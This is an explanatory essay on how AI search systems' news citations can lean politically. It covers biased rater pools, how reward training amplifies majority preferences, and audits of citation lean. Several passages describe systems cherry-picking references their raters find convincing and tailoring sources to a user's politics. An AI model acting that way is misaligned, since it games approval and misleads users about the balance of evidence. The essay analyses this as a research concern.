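# Two ways AI systems skew the sources they cite: biased rater pools and tailoring to each user's politics

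## How AI systems learn which sources to cite, and two ways the choice can be skewed

AI search systems such as ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity and Google's AI search features answer questions in prose and cite web pages. They select the handful of pages each answer is based on, whereas an ordinary search engine gives users a ranked list to choose from. The system's selection matters on political questions because news outlets differ in their politics and a system can find a quotable passage on almost any side of a dispute.

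An AI system has a *default slant* if the sources it cites lean in the same direction for every user. It does *per-user tailoring* if it changes the sources to match the politics it attributes to the user, so that a conservative gets more conservative outlets and a liberal gets more liberal ones for the same question. One system can have both faults.

Suppose a conservative and a liberal each ask whether a higher minimum wage causes job losses. Each answer cites six news outlets, and the system has some indication of each user's politics, perhaps from an earlier conversation. The table shows what four imaginary systems would cite. The numbers are invented, and the default slant could just as easily be to the right.

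| System | Liberal user's sources | Conservative user's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2 left, 2 center, 2 right | 2 left, 2 center, 2 right |
| Default slant | 3 left, 2 center, 1 right | 3 left, 2 center, 1 right |
| Per-user tailoring | 3 left, 2 center, 1 right | 1 left, 2 center, 3 right |
| Both | 4 left, 2 center, 0 right | 2 left, 2 center, 2 right |

The liberal gets the same list from the system with a default slant as from the one that tailors, so nobody could tell the two systems apart from that user's screen. The conservative who uses the system with both faults gets an even list, because the tailoring happens to cancel the slant. ("Even" here means equal thirds, which is only one possible reference mix, the mix of sources against which one measures a slant.)

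### From question to citation

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) describes AI search systems as typically combining a language model with a web search engine. To produce an answer with citations, the system sends a query, the search engine retrieves pages, the system selects passages from those pages, and the language model writes an answer around the passages. Outsiders can't see how the commercial products work internally, but two older research systems are much better documented.

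In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a text-only browser. The model could search Microsoft's Bing, click a link, scroll, find a phrase on a page, or quote an extract. The browser stored each extract with the page's title and domain name. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer with access to only the question and the stored extracts.

A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a DeepMind system that worked more simply. It sent the user's question to Google Search unchanged, then generated many candidate answers, each written from a single retrieved page and containing a verbatim quotation. It returned the candidate with the highest score, so the choice of answer also determined the source.

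A political lean can enter at any of these steps. Bing and Google rank pages before the language model receives them. The search query can also be slanted, whether the system writes it or forwards the user's own words.

### From raters' comparisons to a trained system

AI systems learn to prefer some passages over others partly by training on people's judgments, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides this method into three steps: collecting the feedback, fitting a model that imitates it, and optimizing the AI system against that model. A *rater* is a person, or an AI model standing in for one, who judges which of two or more answers is better. A system's *rater pool* is all the raters whose judgments are used to train it.

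Raters on the WebGPT project read a question and two answers with their quotations. They were instructed to judge how trustworthy the references were, mark how well they supported each claim, and then give an overall verdict. Only the verdict was used in training. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, and raters did not have to do their own research. The project hired 56 contractors, five of whom supplied about half the data. Nakano and colleagues describe the contractors' education (usually an undergraduate degree or more) but not their politics.

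The researchers then trained a *reward model*, a model that learns from raters' choices to predict how good they would find an answer. WebGPT's reward model took in a question, an answer and the answer's quotations, and put out a single number. Training adjusted these numbers until the gap between two answers predicted which one the raters would choose:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

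A one-point gap corresponds to about a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. After training on some 16,000 comparisons, the reward model could score answers that no rater had seen. The researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored higher. They also used rejection sampling, in which the unchanged language model wrote up to 64 answers to a question and they kept the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling improved answer quality more, and in head-to-head comparisons the best of 64 answers beat a single answer from the same model 68% of the time.

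The input to WebGPT's reward model included the domain name of every quoted page. If raters tended to prefer answers that cited a particular outlet, the reward model could therefore learn to score the outlet's name along with the passage. Nakano and colleagues did not report whether this happened. GopherCite's reward model received the page's title and the quotation, so it could see an outlet's name only if the name appeared in one of them.

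Researchers also choose their raters. Menick and colleagues kept only contractors who agreed with the researchers' own preferences on at least 85% of test comparisons, and collected 33,242 rated pairs from them. This is ordinary quality control, but it also makes the pool resemble the researchers. Casper and colleagues see a clear selection effect in a similar practice at OpenAI, though they add that nobody has established why ChatGPT models became more politically biased after this kind of training. The reward model learns a single way of scoring answers from all the raters' choices, so a pool that leans one way can skew the scores that shape every user's answers.

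### An early warning about convincing sources

Having a model quote its sources was meant to make the rater's job easier, because checking a claim against a quotation is far simpler than verifying it independently. But the rater sees only the evidence the model selected, and can judge whether it supports the answer but not what the model left out.

Nakano and colleagues wrote that the procedure they were already using gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers [raters] to find convincing", whether or not those references represent a fair assessment of the evidence. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

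Menick and colleagues raised much the same concerns. A quotation can be cherry-picked, its source can be unreliable, and an answer on a contentious matter can present one view as the truth when society has not reached agreement. Their raters marked the claim that drinking Red Bull gives you wings as "supported" because a page quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues also say that standard ways of cleaning up rating data can make the problem worse by reducing a range of opinions to the majority vote.

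The evidence at the time was thin. Nakano and colleagues pointed to WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question as an early sign of cherry-picking. They tested this by asking about ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, wording each question in a skeptical, a neutral and an affirming way (an affirming version was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?"). Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, though the sample was too small to be sure. The models refuted the false belief more often than they endorsed it, and the stance of the question had no clear effect on whether they refuted or endorsed it. OpenAI was less cautious in its public announcement of WebGPT, writing that the model "tends to reinforce the existing beliefs of users". Nobody in either project measured the political lean of the cited outlets.

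The worry about political skew goes slightly beyond what these researchers wrote. What people find convincing depends partly on their politics. If most raters are liberal and find liberal magazines convincing, training can push a system to cite liberal magazines to everyone. And if a system learns to pick references that convince the person asking, it may pick different ones for a conservative than for a liberal.

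### What a source's lean measures

Judging whether a citation leans left requires knowing the outlet's *source lean*, which is its position on a left-to-right political scale. A rating body can assign this position, or a researcher can derive it from the outlet's audience. The two methods measure rather different things.

AllSides, an American company that rates media bias, measures how Americans perceive an outlet. Panels of six to nine reviewers from the left, center and right examine its coverage, and in separate surveys members of the public rate its articles with the branding removed. The scale runs from −6 to +6, and scores between −0.99 and +0.99 count as center. AllSides scores the news agency Reuters at −0.8, which is center but close to "Lean Left". The company also collects open votes from its readers but doesn't let them decide a rating. It explains that if every voter were liberal,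 an outlet that Americans on average consider Left might be rated Center because it matches the voters' own views. The same reasoning applies to the raters who train an AI system.

The website Media Bias/Fact Check rates an outlet by what it promotes. Under the site's *Methodology*, human reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories, then score the outlet from −10 to +10. The outlet's economic ideology and social values each count for 35% of the score, and balance in its news reporting and in its editorials each count for 15%. The site acknowledges that the scale remains tied to American politics.

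Audience-based scores ignore the content and ask who passes it on. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts to US voter records and counted which web domains their owners linked to between 2011 and 2022. If *r* is the share of the panel's Republicans who linked to an outlet and *d* the share of its Democrats, then

source lean = (*r* − *d*) / (*r* + *d*)

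which runs from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). An outlet that 3% of the Republicans and 1% of the Democrats shared would score +0.5. The great advantage is coverage, since the method yields scores for over 129,000 domains, and they agree well with existing classifications.

In the study of AI search, Yang used these scores and treated everything between −0.33 and +0.33 as center. An outlet falls outside the center only when one party's users share it at about twice the rate of the other's. The *New York Times*, CNN and the *Guardian* all count as center, which will surprise many American readers. Most of the outlets that AI systems cite also count as center, and a stricter cut-off would produce a quite different headline figure from the same citations. The scores also work poorly for foreign outlets. The Chinese portal sina.com.cn and the Russian business site rbc.ru are scored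 as left-leaning, but their scores reflect which American voters link to them and very little about their politics.

Whatever the method, the score applies to a whole outlet, but an AI system cites individual articles. A conservative newspaper's plain report of the latest employment figures and its editorial against the minimum wage therefore get the same lean score. Ad Fontes Media, another rating company, scores individual articles but then combines the scores into one figure for the outlet, which hides the differences between articles. AllSides' *Learn About Bias* mentions separate ratings for news and opinion only "in some cases". So a system could tailor its citations by showing one user an outlet's news report and another its opinion column, and counting outlets would not reveal it.

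An outlet's political lean is also separate from its quality. AllSides does not rate accuracy, because a publication can be accurate and still biased. A review of such bias charts by Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, included the objection that readers would learn more from the quality of an outlet's reporting and editing. A system that stops citing a sloppy outlet will change the average lean of its citations, even though the reason was not political.

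### A shift in the average and a difference between users

Using each source's numerical lean, we can define the two patterns exactly for any given question. Each user's answer gets a score, which is the average lean of the sources it cites. The default slant is the mean score across users, counting liberals and conservatives equally, minus the reference mix's score. Tailoring is the conservative user's score minus the liberal user's.

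In the minimum-wage example, each left outlet scores −1, each center outlet 0 and each right outlet +1. The system with only a default slant has a mean of −0.33 and no difference between users. The tailoring system has a mean of zero and a difference of 0.67. The system with both faults has a mean of −0.33 and a difference of 0.67, so neither number determines the other.

Both definitions describe the output without specifying its cause. A leftward default slant might come from the raters, and only that part is called *rater-pool slant*. It might also come from the language model's initial training text, the search engine's ranking, or the supply of pages on the topic. Yang analyzed more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models and found that all three providers cited left-leaning news sources far more often than right-leaning ones, but could not identify the cause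 from observed citations. Yang also reviews earlier audits that found a leftward tendency in Google's search results for users of differing politics. A system that retrieves pages through such an engine could show the same tendency even if its raters did not contribute to it.

Tailoring can also have more than one cause. Those audits also found that the political leaning of a query affects the leaning of the results. A conservative who asks about "job-killing wage mandates" and a liberal who asks about "a living wage" may get different outlets because the search engine matched their words, even if the language model never estimated their politics.

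## How a politically skewed rater pool shifts everyone's sources

Raters are one of several possible causes of a default slant. To see how much slant they could cause on their own, suppose they compare two answers an AI system wrote to the minimum-wage question. Both answers make the same claims equally well, but one cites left-leaning outlets and the other cites right-leaning ones.

### From mixed raters to a single score

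Let *p* be the share of raters who are Democrats, and let the rest be Republicans. A Democrat picks the left-cited answer with probability *a*, and a Republican picks it with probability *b*. The reward model sees the question and the answers but nothing about who judged them. The best it can do is learn a gap between the two scores, Δ, that reproduces the overall vote:

σ(Δ) = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

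Here σ is the logistic function, which WebGPT's reward model used to turn a score gap into a probability.

In an invented example, Democrats pick the left-cited answer 70% of the time and Republicans pick it 35% of the time. If 70% of the raters are Democrats, the left-cited answer wins 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 59.5% of comparisons, and Δ is about 0.385.

Hiring equal numbers from each party does not remove the slant. The left-cited answer still wins 52.5% of the time, because Democrats in this example prefer it 70% of the time (*a*) and Republicans 35% (*b*). If *p* is the share of raters who are Democrats, the two answers tie when *p*(*a* − ½) = (1 − *p*)(½ − *b*), which happens at about 43% Democrats. A different question or pair of outlets would change *a* and *b*, and therefore the share of Democrats needed for a tie.

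Every user's answers then depend on the same Δ, so the result is a default slant with no tailoring. This assumes that the reward model can tell the outlets apart, as WebGPT's could from the domain names, and that the question doesn't reveal the rater's politics. If raters write their own questions, partisan wording can reveal their politics, and the reward model can then learn a different Δ for each side.

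### How training enlarges a small majority

A system that cited left-leaning outlets in 59.5% of its answers would at least reflect its raters. Standard training pushes that share much higher because it trains the system to maximize the score.

Developers usually restrain this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a strength β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have shifted. If *q*₀ is the share of left-cited answers before training and *q* the share afterwards, training looks for the *q* that maximizes

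*q*Δ − β [ *q* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)) ]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*q* / (1 − *q*) = *q*₀ / (1 − *q*₀) × e^(Δ/β)

So training multiplies the starting odds by e^(Δ/β). With even starting odds and β = 0.2, the multiplier is about 6.8, and the 59.5% majority becomes 87% of answers. The table shows the results for other pools.

| Democrats among raters | Comparisons won by the left-cited answer | Left-cited answers after training, β = 0.2 | Left-cited answers after training, β = 0.1 |
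|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 59.5% | 87% | 98% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 62% | 73% |
| 43% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 45.5% | 29% | 14% |

Suppose the sources in the left-cited answer have an average lean of −0.5, those in the right-cited answer average +0.5, and the reference mix is even. Citing in proportion to the raters' votes would give a default slant of about −0.10, but training with β = 0.2 gives −0.37.

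*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the same result for any two outputs on which raters disagree. It reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the 0.2 used here skews outputs less than usual. At β = 0.1, if 80% of raters prefer one output, the model produces it 99.9999% of the time.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse". With no penalty for moving away from the original model, the trained model would always give the answer that a 51% majority of raters prefers. They also show that the distortion remains even when the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly, so collecting more ratings or fitting them better would not fix it.

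Real training rarely reaches the formula's optimum. Developers can stop training early, as Xiao and colleagues believe OpenAI does. WebGPT's most successful method, keeping the best of 64 answers, has no β and behaves somewhat differently. If the 64 answers differed only in their sources, one citing left-leaning sources would win unless all 64 cited right-leaning ones. But answers also differ in quality. If those differences give the scores a standard deviation of one point, a gap of 0.385 points would mean that roughly 70% of winning answers cite left-leaning sources.

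When the rater pool is evenly split, Δ is zero and the trained model keeps its starting odds, so a model that cited left-leaning outlets 60% of the time before training still does so afterwards. Xiao and colleagues point out that the penalty itself carries the starting model's bias into the trained one.

### Pooled ratings as an election

With two answers, pooling amounts to a majority vote. Real systems choose among many possible answers, so the voting rule matters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when ratings depend on "hidden context", the standard method produces a reward model that ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats each of the alternatives. Hidden context is anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. The proof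 assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn at random.

Suppose three answers cite a liberal magazine, a wire service and a conservative magazine, respectively. Democrats make up 60% of the raters and rank the answers in that order. Republicans, the other 40%, put the wire service first, the conservative magazine second and the liberal magazine last. The liberal magazine wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two, so its average win rate is 60%. The wire service wins 40% against the liberal magazine and 100% against the conservative one, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore gives the wire service the highest score, although a majority of raters prefer the liberal magazine to it.

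The Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure. For citations it might be welcome, since here it favors a source that both parties accept. But the outcome depends on which answers are compared, and the liberal magazine wins if the conservative one is left out.

The Borda count also doesn't account for how much is at stake for each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot trained on feedback from mostly high-income customers, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

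Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. In the two-answer example, suppose the Republican 30% chose the right-cited answer every time, regardless of merit. The left-cited answer's share would fall from 59.5% to 49%, reversing the slant. If the Democrats also chose their side's answer every time, the left-cited share would rise to 70%.

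This kind of disagreement can be detected even when nobody has recorded who the raters were. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and measured how much of the variation in scores the answer itself explained. The figure was 0.89 for helpfulness ratings alone and 0.77 for harmlessness ratings alone, but it fell to 0.53 when they mixed the two without labels. They did not try the method on political disagreement. A similar drop there would show that raters were split, but not that party was the reason.

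### How differently partisans treat news outlets

The values of *a* and *b* above are invented, and nobody has published real ones. The nearest evidence is about trust. For *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 9,482 American adults in March 2025 about 30 news sources. Among Democrats, 58% trusted CNN and 14% distrusted it, while 21% of Republicans trusted it and 58% distrusted it. Fox News came out nearly the other way round: 56% of Republicans trusted it and 64% of Democrats distrusted it. (Both groups include independents who lean toward the party.)

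Overall, however, Democrats trusted the outlets more than Republicans did. More than four in ten Democrats trusted each of ten outlets, including the BBC, the Associated Press and the *New York Times*, but only a few outlets were trusted by more than a quarter of Republicans. The Associated Press (2025) reported from the same survey that Republicans were more likely to trust than distrust just eight of the 30 outlets, and that this was true of both parties only for *Forbes* and the *Wall Street Journal*. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2025* (2025), which used a different list, found more agreement, with 27% of its outlets having net positive trust in both parties, up from 13% a year earlier.

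These gaps suggest that the choice of outlets being compared matters as much as the makeup of the rater pool. Raters could split sharply between an answer that cites CNN and one that cites Fox News, but they might not split at all between *Forbes* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Raters also can't mark an answer down for citing an outlet they don't recognize, and only 19% of Democrats had heard of the Tucker Carlson Network.

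Trusting an outlet in a survey also differs from choosing an answer that cites it, because raters judge the whole answer and the outlet's name is only a small part. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied how people choose between answers with citations in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. After a wide search, they found only two datasets in which people had compared such answers and stated a clear preference. Both cover scientific questions, and the larger one contains 12,249 comparisons based on the votes of 102 researchers.

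Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of citations while holding the length and content of the answers fixed. When an answer's advantage in source variety grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in its advantage in number of citations lowered that chance by 3.5 points. The raters were experts judging research papers, so we can't infer from the results how a partisan would react to Fox News. But the results do suggest that my invented 20-point and 15-point preferences could be far too large.

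Smaller preferences would still matter after training. If Democrats chose the left-cited answer 53% of the time and Republicans 48%, a pool that was 70% Democratic would favor it in 51.5% of comparisons. After training, the model would give the left-cited answer 57% of the time at β = 0.2 and 65% at β = 0.1.

Even less is public about *p*. The main disclosure comes from OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) describe InstructGPT's raters as mostly young, Southeast Asian and white, and college-educated, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. Age and education only weakly predict party, and American party labels may mean little to a rater who lives elsewhere. Santurkar and colleagues add that OpenAI had not disclosed who rated answers for its production systems.

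### Left-leaning models without left-leaning raters

Two early studies made many people suspect the raters. Both measured opinions rather than sources, on models that are now long out of date.

Santurkar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's untuned model davinci scored 0.773 with conservatives and 0.774 with liberals. Its feedback-trained successor, text-davinci-003, matched both groups less closely, especially conservatives, scoring 0.683 and 0.721. It also typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, as the amplification formula would predict. The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled the InstructGPT raters. This is consistent with a rater-pool slant but far from proof, because other parts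 of the training had also changed. A feedback-tuned model from AI21 Labs showed no comparable shift.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues generated 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements matched by topic and had three public reward models score them. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

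In a more revealing experiment, Fulay and colleagues removed the raters' preferences by training new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets of facts and three sizes of base model. They searched the datasets for political content, found very little (about 2% at most) and removed it. Even so, 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size favored the left-leaning statements. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labor unions but reversed on taxation.

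The researchers could not fully explain this lean. Perhaps true statements and left-leaning statements shared a style, such as using fewer negations. To check, they trained a very simple model that used only short word sequences. It reproduced the lean on the facts they had generated with AI, but showed no clear match on the other three collections. Whatever the cause, a reward model can lean left without any partisan raters, so its lean does not reveal the politics of its rater pool.

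Part of the explanation may lie in the base model. Developers build a reward model by retraining an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested what carries over from the original. The researchers trained reward models on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama with identical ratings and settings, then had them rank one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma versions did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The gap narrowed with more training data, but closing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons.

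The reward models of WebGPT and GopherCite learned from far fewer comparisons. Christian and colleagues did not measure politics or sources, and their reward models were small. But if attitudes to news outlets behave in the same way, so few comparisons would not fully overwrite what the base model had learned. The equation for Δ, however, assumes enough data for the raters to determine the score completely.

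The direction of the lean is also less settled than the early studies made it seem. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven public reward models with survey respondents and found that the models agreed most with people from the American South with less formal education. Fulay and colleagues had found that one of those models, UltraRM, leaned left. They tested it on matched political statements, while Elle used survey questions on everything from science to personal relationships. A model can prefer the liberal statement about climate change and still resemble less-educated Southerners across hundreds of other questions. Neither result predicts which outlets a system will cite.

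### When the rater is an AI model

Developers often use AI models as judges instead of human raters because the models are cheap and fast. If one model makes every comparison, it is the whole rater pool, and σ(Δ) is the rate at which it picks the left-cited answer.

Disagreement among human raters limits Δ. Even if all raters voted strictly by party, a pool that was 70% Democratic would pick the left-cited answer in only 70% of comparisons. A single judge has no opposing raters to offset its preference. If it picks the left-cited answer 95% of the time, training at β = 0.2 with even starting odds makes nearly every answer left-cited.

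AI judges react to outlet names. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlet labels, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favored some labels over others, and the larger models had stronger preferences.

Khan and colleagues then tested models on real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, with one article each from the left, center and right. The models chose an article with the outlet names hidden, shown or swapped. Most of the larger models tended to choose left and center outlets when the names were shown. They would also choose right-leaning articles labeled with the name of a left or center outlet, so the name had an effect separate from the article's content. Telling the models not to favor any outlet did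 little, and sometimes strengthened the preference.

Using a panel of several AI judges may not reduce the slant much. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences ranked outlets in similar orders, possibly because they had learned from much the same web text. Judges that share a preference can't offset each other's slant, as human raters who disagree partly can. However, two models built on the same version of Llama had markedly different preferences after further training that differed, so a developer may be able to change what a judge favors.

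It is less clear that the preference is political. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed models screenshots of articles on non-political subjects, changing only the name at the top. They asked the models whether this was a credible news source and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For one model, the probability of "yes" was about 1% with the *National Enquirer*'s name and 99.8% with the *New York Times*'s. The order of the eight outlets closely followed Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting, with a correlation of 0.88.

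A judge like that may favor outlets with a reputation for accuracy. If those outlets are also left of center, its choices would slant left by default, without any political motive. But a reputation can be wrong, and it can outweigh the evidence. The model rated the conservative *Daily Mail* above the left-leaning *Daily Mirror*, although Media Bias/Fact Check ranks the *Mirror* higher. When Liao and Cao put a respected name on an article full of warning signs, the model still judged it credible.

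Not every kind of prestige has this effect. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims and varied the citations attached to each claim. Adding any citation, real or fabricated, made the models produce more false statements, but the prestige of the cited venue made almost no difference. Because they counted errors instead of asking for a preference between two answers, their finding limits Khan and colleagues' result without contradicting it.

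AI judges can also differ from people in how they treat citations generally. In the larger of Hou and colleagues' datasets, citing more varied sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 5 to 8 points with four AI judges, compared with 1.8 points with humans. The humans could open the cited papers, while the AI judges had only the citations and the answer's text.

Reading a judge's explanations is unlikely to expose the problem. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI judges compared answers labeled as written by an expert, an ordinary human, an AI model or an unknown author, and favored them in that order. On one set of everyday questions, swapping the "human" and "AI" labels shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its written reasons never mentioned the labels.

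## What AI systems cite by default, and whether raters explain it

Most audits of AI search have found that news citations lean left, mainly because right-leaning outlets hardly appear. In the largest audit, Yang analyzed 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025 on AI Search Arena, a website where users ask a question and choose the better of two AI search models' answers. The conversations contained about 65,000 answers from 12 models. Of the 366,087 citations in those answers, 32,865 (9%) went to news outlets.

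The table breaks down those news citations by provider. The last column is the average lean of each provider's citations, where left-leaning is −1, center is 0 and right-leaning is +1.

| Provider | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High-quality outlets | Average lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% | −0.14 |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% | −0.26 |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% | −0.22 |

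Center outlets received nearly all the rest. Reuters and the Associated Press alone account for 35% of the OpenAI models' news citations.

Part of the left-leaning share comes from foreign outlets, for which Yang's audience-based scores work poorly. *El País*, *Le Monde* and the Russian site rbc.ru account for about a quarter of OpenAI's left-leaning citations, and Al Jazeera, which also counts as left-leaning, is among the three news sites that Google's models cited most. Still, left-leaning citations outnumber right-leaning ones by about 20 to 1 at Perplexity and by more at OpenAI and Google.

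The imbalance remained after Yang controlled for the question's topic and purpose, the user's country and the length of the answer. But most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, sports and entertainment, so the audit is weak evidence of what the systems cite on disputed political questions.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search systems (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode) with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. Most of the queries came from trending topics in the summer of 2025, and 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora. To limit personalization, the researchers used private browsing windows and switched off ChatGPT's memory. By Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, both the average and the median source were left of center on all eight services.

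The AI systems cited fewer pages per answer than the ordinary search engines (4.3 against 10.3), so one partisan outlet has more weight in an AI answer. Zhang and colleagues call Grok the least neutral system because the political leanings of its sources averaged exactly zero in only 16% of its answers. But an answer that cites a single outlet slightly to either side of zero fails this test, and the 16% figure doesn't show which way Grok leans.

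Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, may lean less to the left than the results below them. For *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Aral, Li and Zuo ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and collected 2.8 million results from 243 countries. Compared with the ordinary results, the AI Overviews cited significantly fewer left-leaning sources, significantly more center and right-leaning sources, and more sources with low credibility. According to Yang's review, Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025) similarly found an AI search tool slightly less left-leaning than Google News. These findings don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, because an AI system can lean left but do so less than a conventional search engine.

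One audit found that Google's Gemini tended to cite Icelandic outlets with right-leaning audiences. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the audit, which was done ahead of a referendum scheduled for August 2026 on resuming talks to join the EU. The researchers had Gemini search the web to answer 287 questions for Evrópuvefur, a public service run by the University of Iceland that answers questions about the EU. They scored Icelandic outlets by the share of their audience on the right minus the share on the left, relative to the national population. Of the 153 references they could match to a surveyed outlet, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences, and the average lean was +0.17.

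That lean disappeared when the researchers repeated the exercise with a different output format. They used the same model, questions and search tool with a nearly identical prompt, but had the model return its citations as a structured list instead of writing them into its answer. The average lean was −0.01, and the model cited RÚV, the public broadcaster, 50 times, up from zero in the first run. The researchers did the second run both with and without a list of recommended sites, and these two figures were the same each time. The first and second runs were a few days apart, so the output format may not fully explain the change. The raters can't have caused it, because both runs used the same trained model.

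### The outlet's name or the article's content

An audit of finished answers can't show whether a system favored an article for its outlet or its content. To separate the two, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, collected 1,340 news events from 2024, each with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. They asked five language models a question about each event and had them answer with citations, using a passage of about 89 words from each article, labeled with the outlet's name. Human judges had found the two passages equally relevant to the question in 94% of a sample of 50 pairs.

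The researchers measured the lean as

(left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

All five models cited the left-leaning article more often than the right-leaning one, by between 5 and 11 percentage points. The largest gap was 10.6 points, for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which gave about 55% of its citations to the left-leaning article and 45% to the right-leaning one. GPT-4o's gap was 9.2 points.

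Dai and colleagues then removed the outlet names, and in another version swapped them between the two articles. If the content contributes a lean of *c*, the names contribute a lean of *n*, and the two simply add up, the total should be *c* + *n* with the correct names, *c* with no names and *c* − *n* with swapped names. Removing the names should therefore change the lean by *n*, and swapping them should change it by a further *n*. The two measured changes were nearly equal, as this predicts. Without names the models still leaned slightly left, so the content had some effect, but the names had a larger one.

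GPT-4o could tell whether an article was from the left or the right 64% of the time from the text alone, and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone. But an outlet's name also carries its reputation for accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models were using the outlet's politics or its reputation.

This agrees with the larger AllSides experiment by Khan and colleagues, where source names could outweigh content. The models tested chose fewer right-leaning articles even with the names hidden, and showing the names widened the gap.

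Asking models to be neutral didn't help in either study. Dai and colleagues told the models either to keep their citations unbiased or to analyze each source's political bias first and then be unbiased. In nearly all cases, the citations moved further left. Khan and colleagues had more success in a different task, where models chose sellers on Amazon. When told to prioritize price, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. Models may be better at giving weight to something they are told to consider than at ignoring a name they can see.

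These experiments used older models, but the lean persists in newer ones. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested six current models with balanced search results and no stored memory of the user, and found that their first three citations leaned left by 0.10 to 0.36.

### Causes other than raters

A model could learn to favor certain outlets from the text it first trained on. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the public training sets of three open models and used AI classifiers to sort the documents by political lean. Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training text correlated strongly (0.88) with the positions the models took. Most of the models showed this pattern before any later training.

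*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points to a later stage. Before instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot, three models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers to survey questions. Afterwards, their answers were as consistent as those of strong partisans. Both findings could be true if a model learns political associations in the first stage and instruction tuning makes it express them consistently. Neither study measured citations, though.

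Simple word association doesn't explain which outlets a model prefers either. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for outlet names near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared near it often, but the models ranked it low. CNN and the BBC appeared near it less often, but the models ranked them high. What people write about an outlet may matter more than how often they mention it, but Khan and colleagues did not trace the preferences to any particular text.

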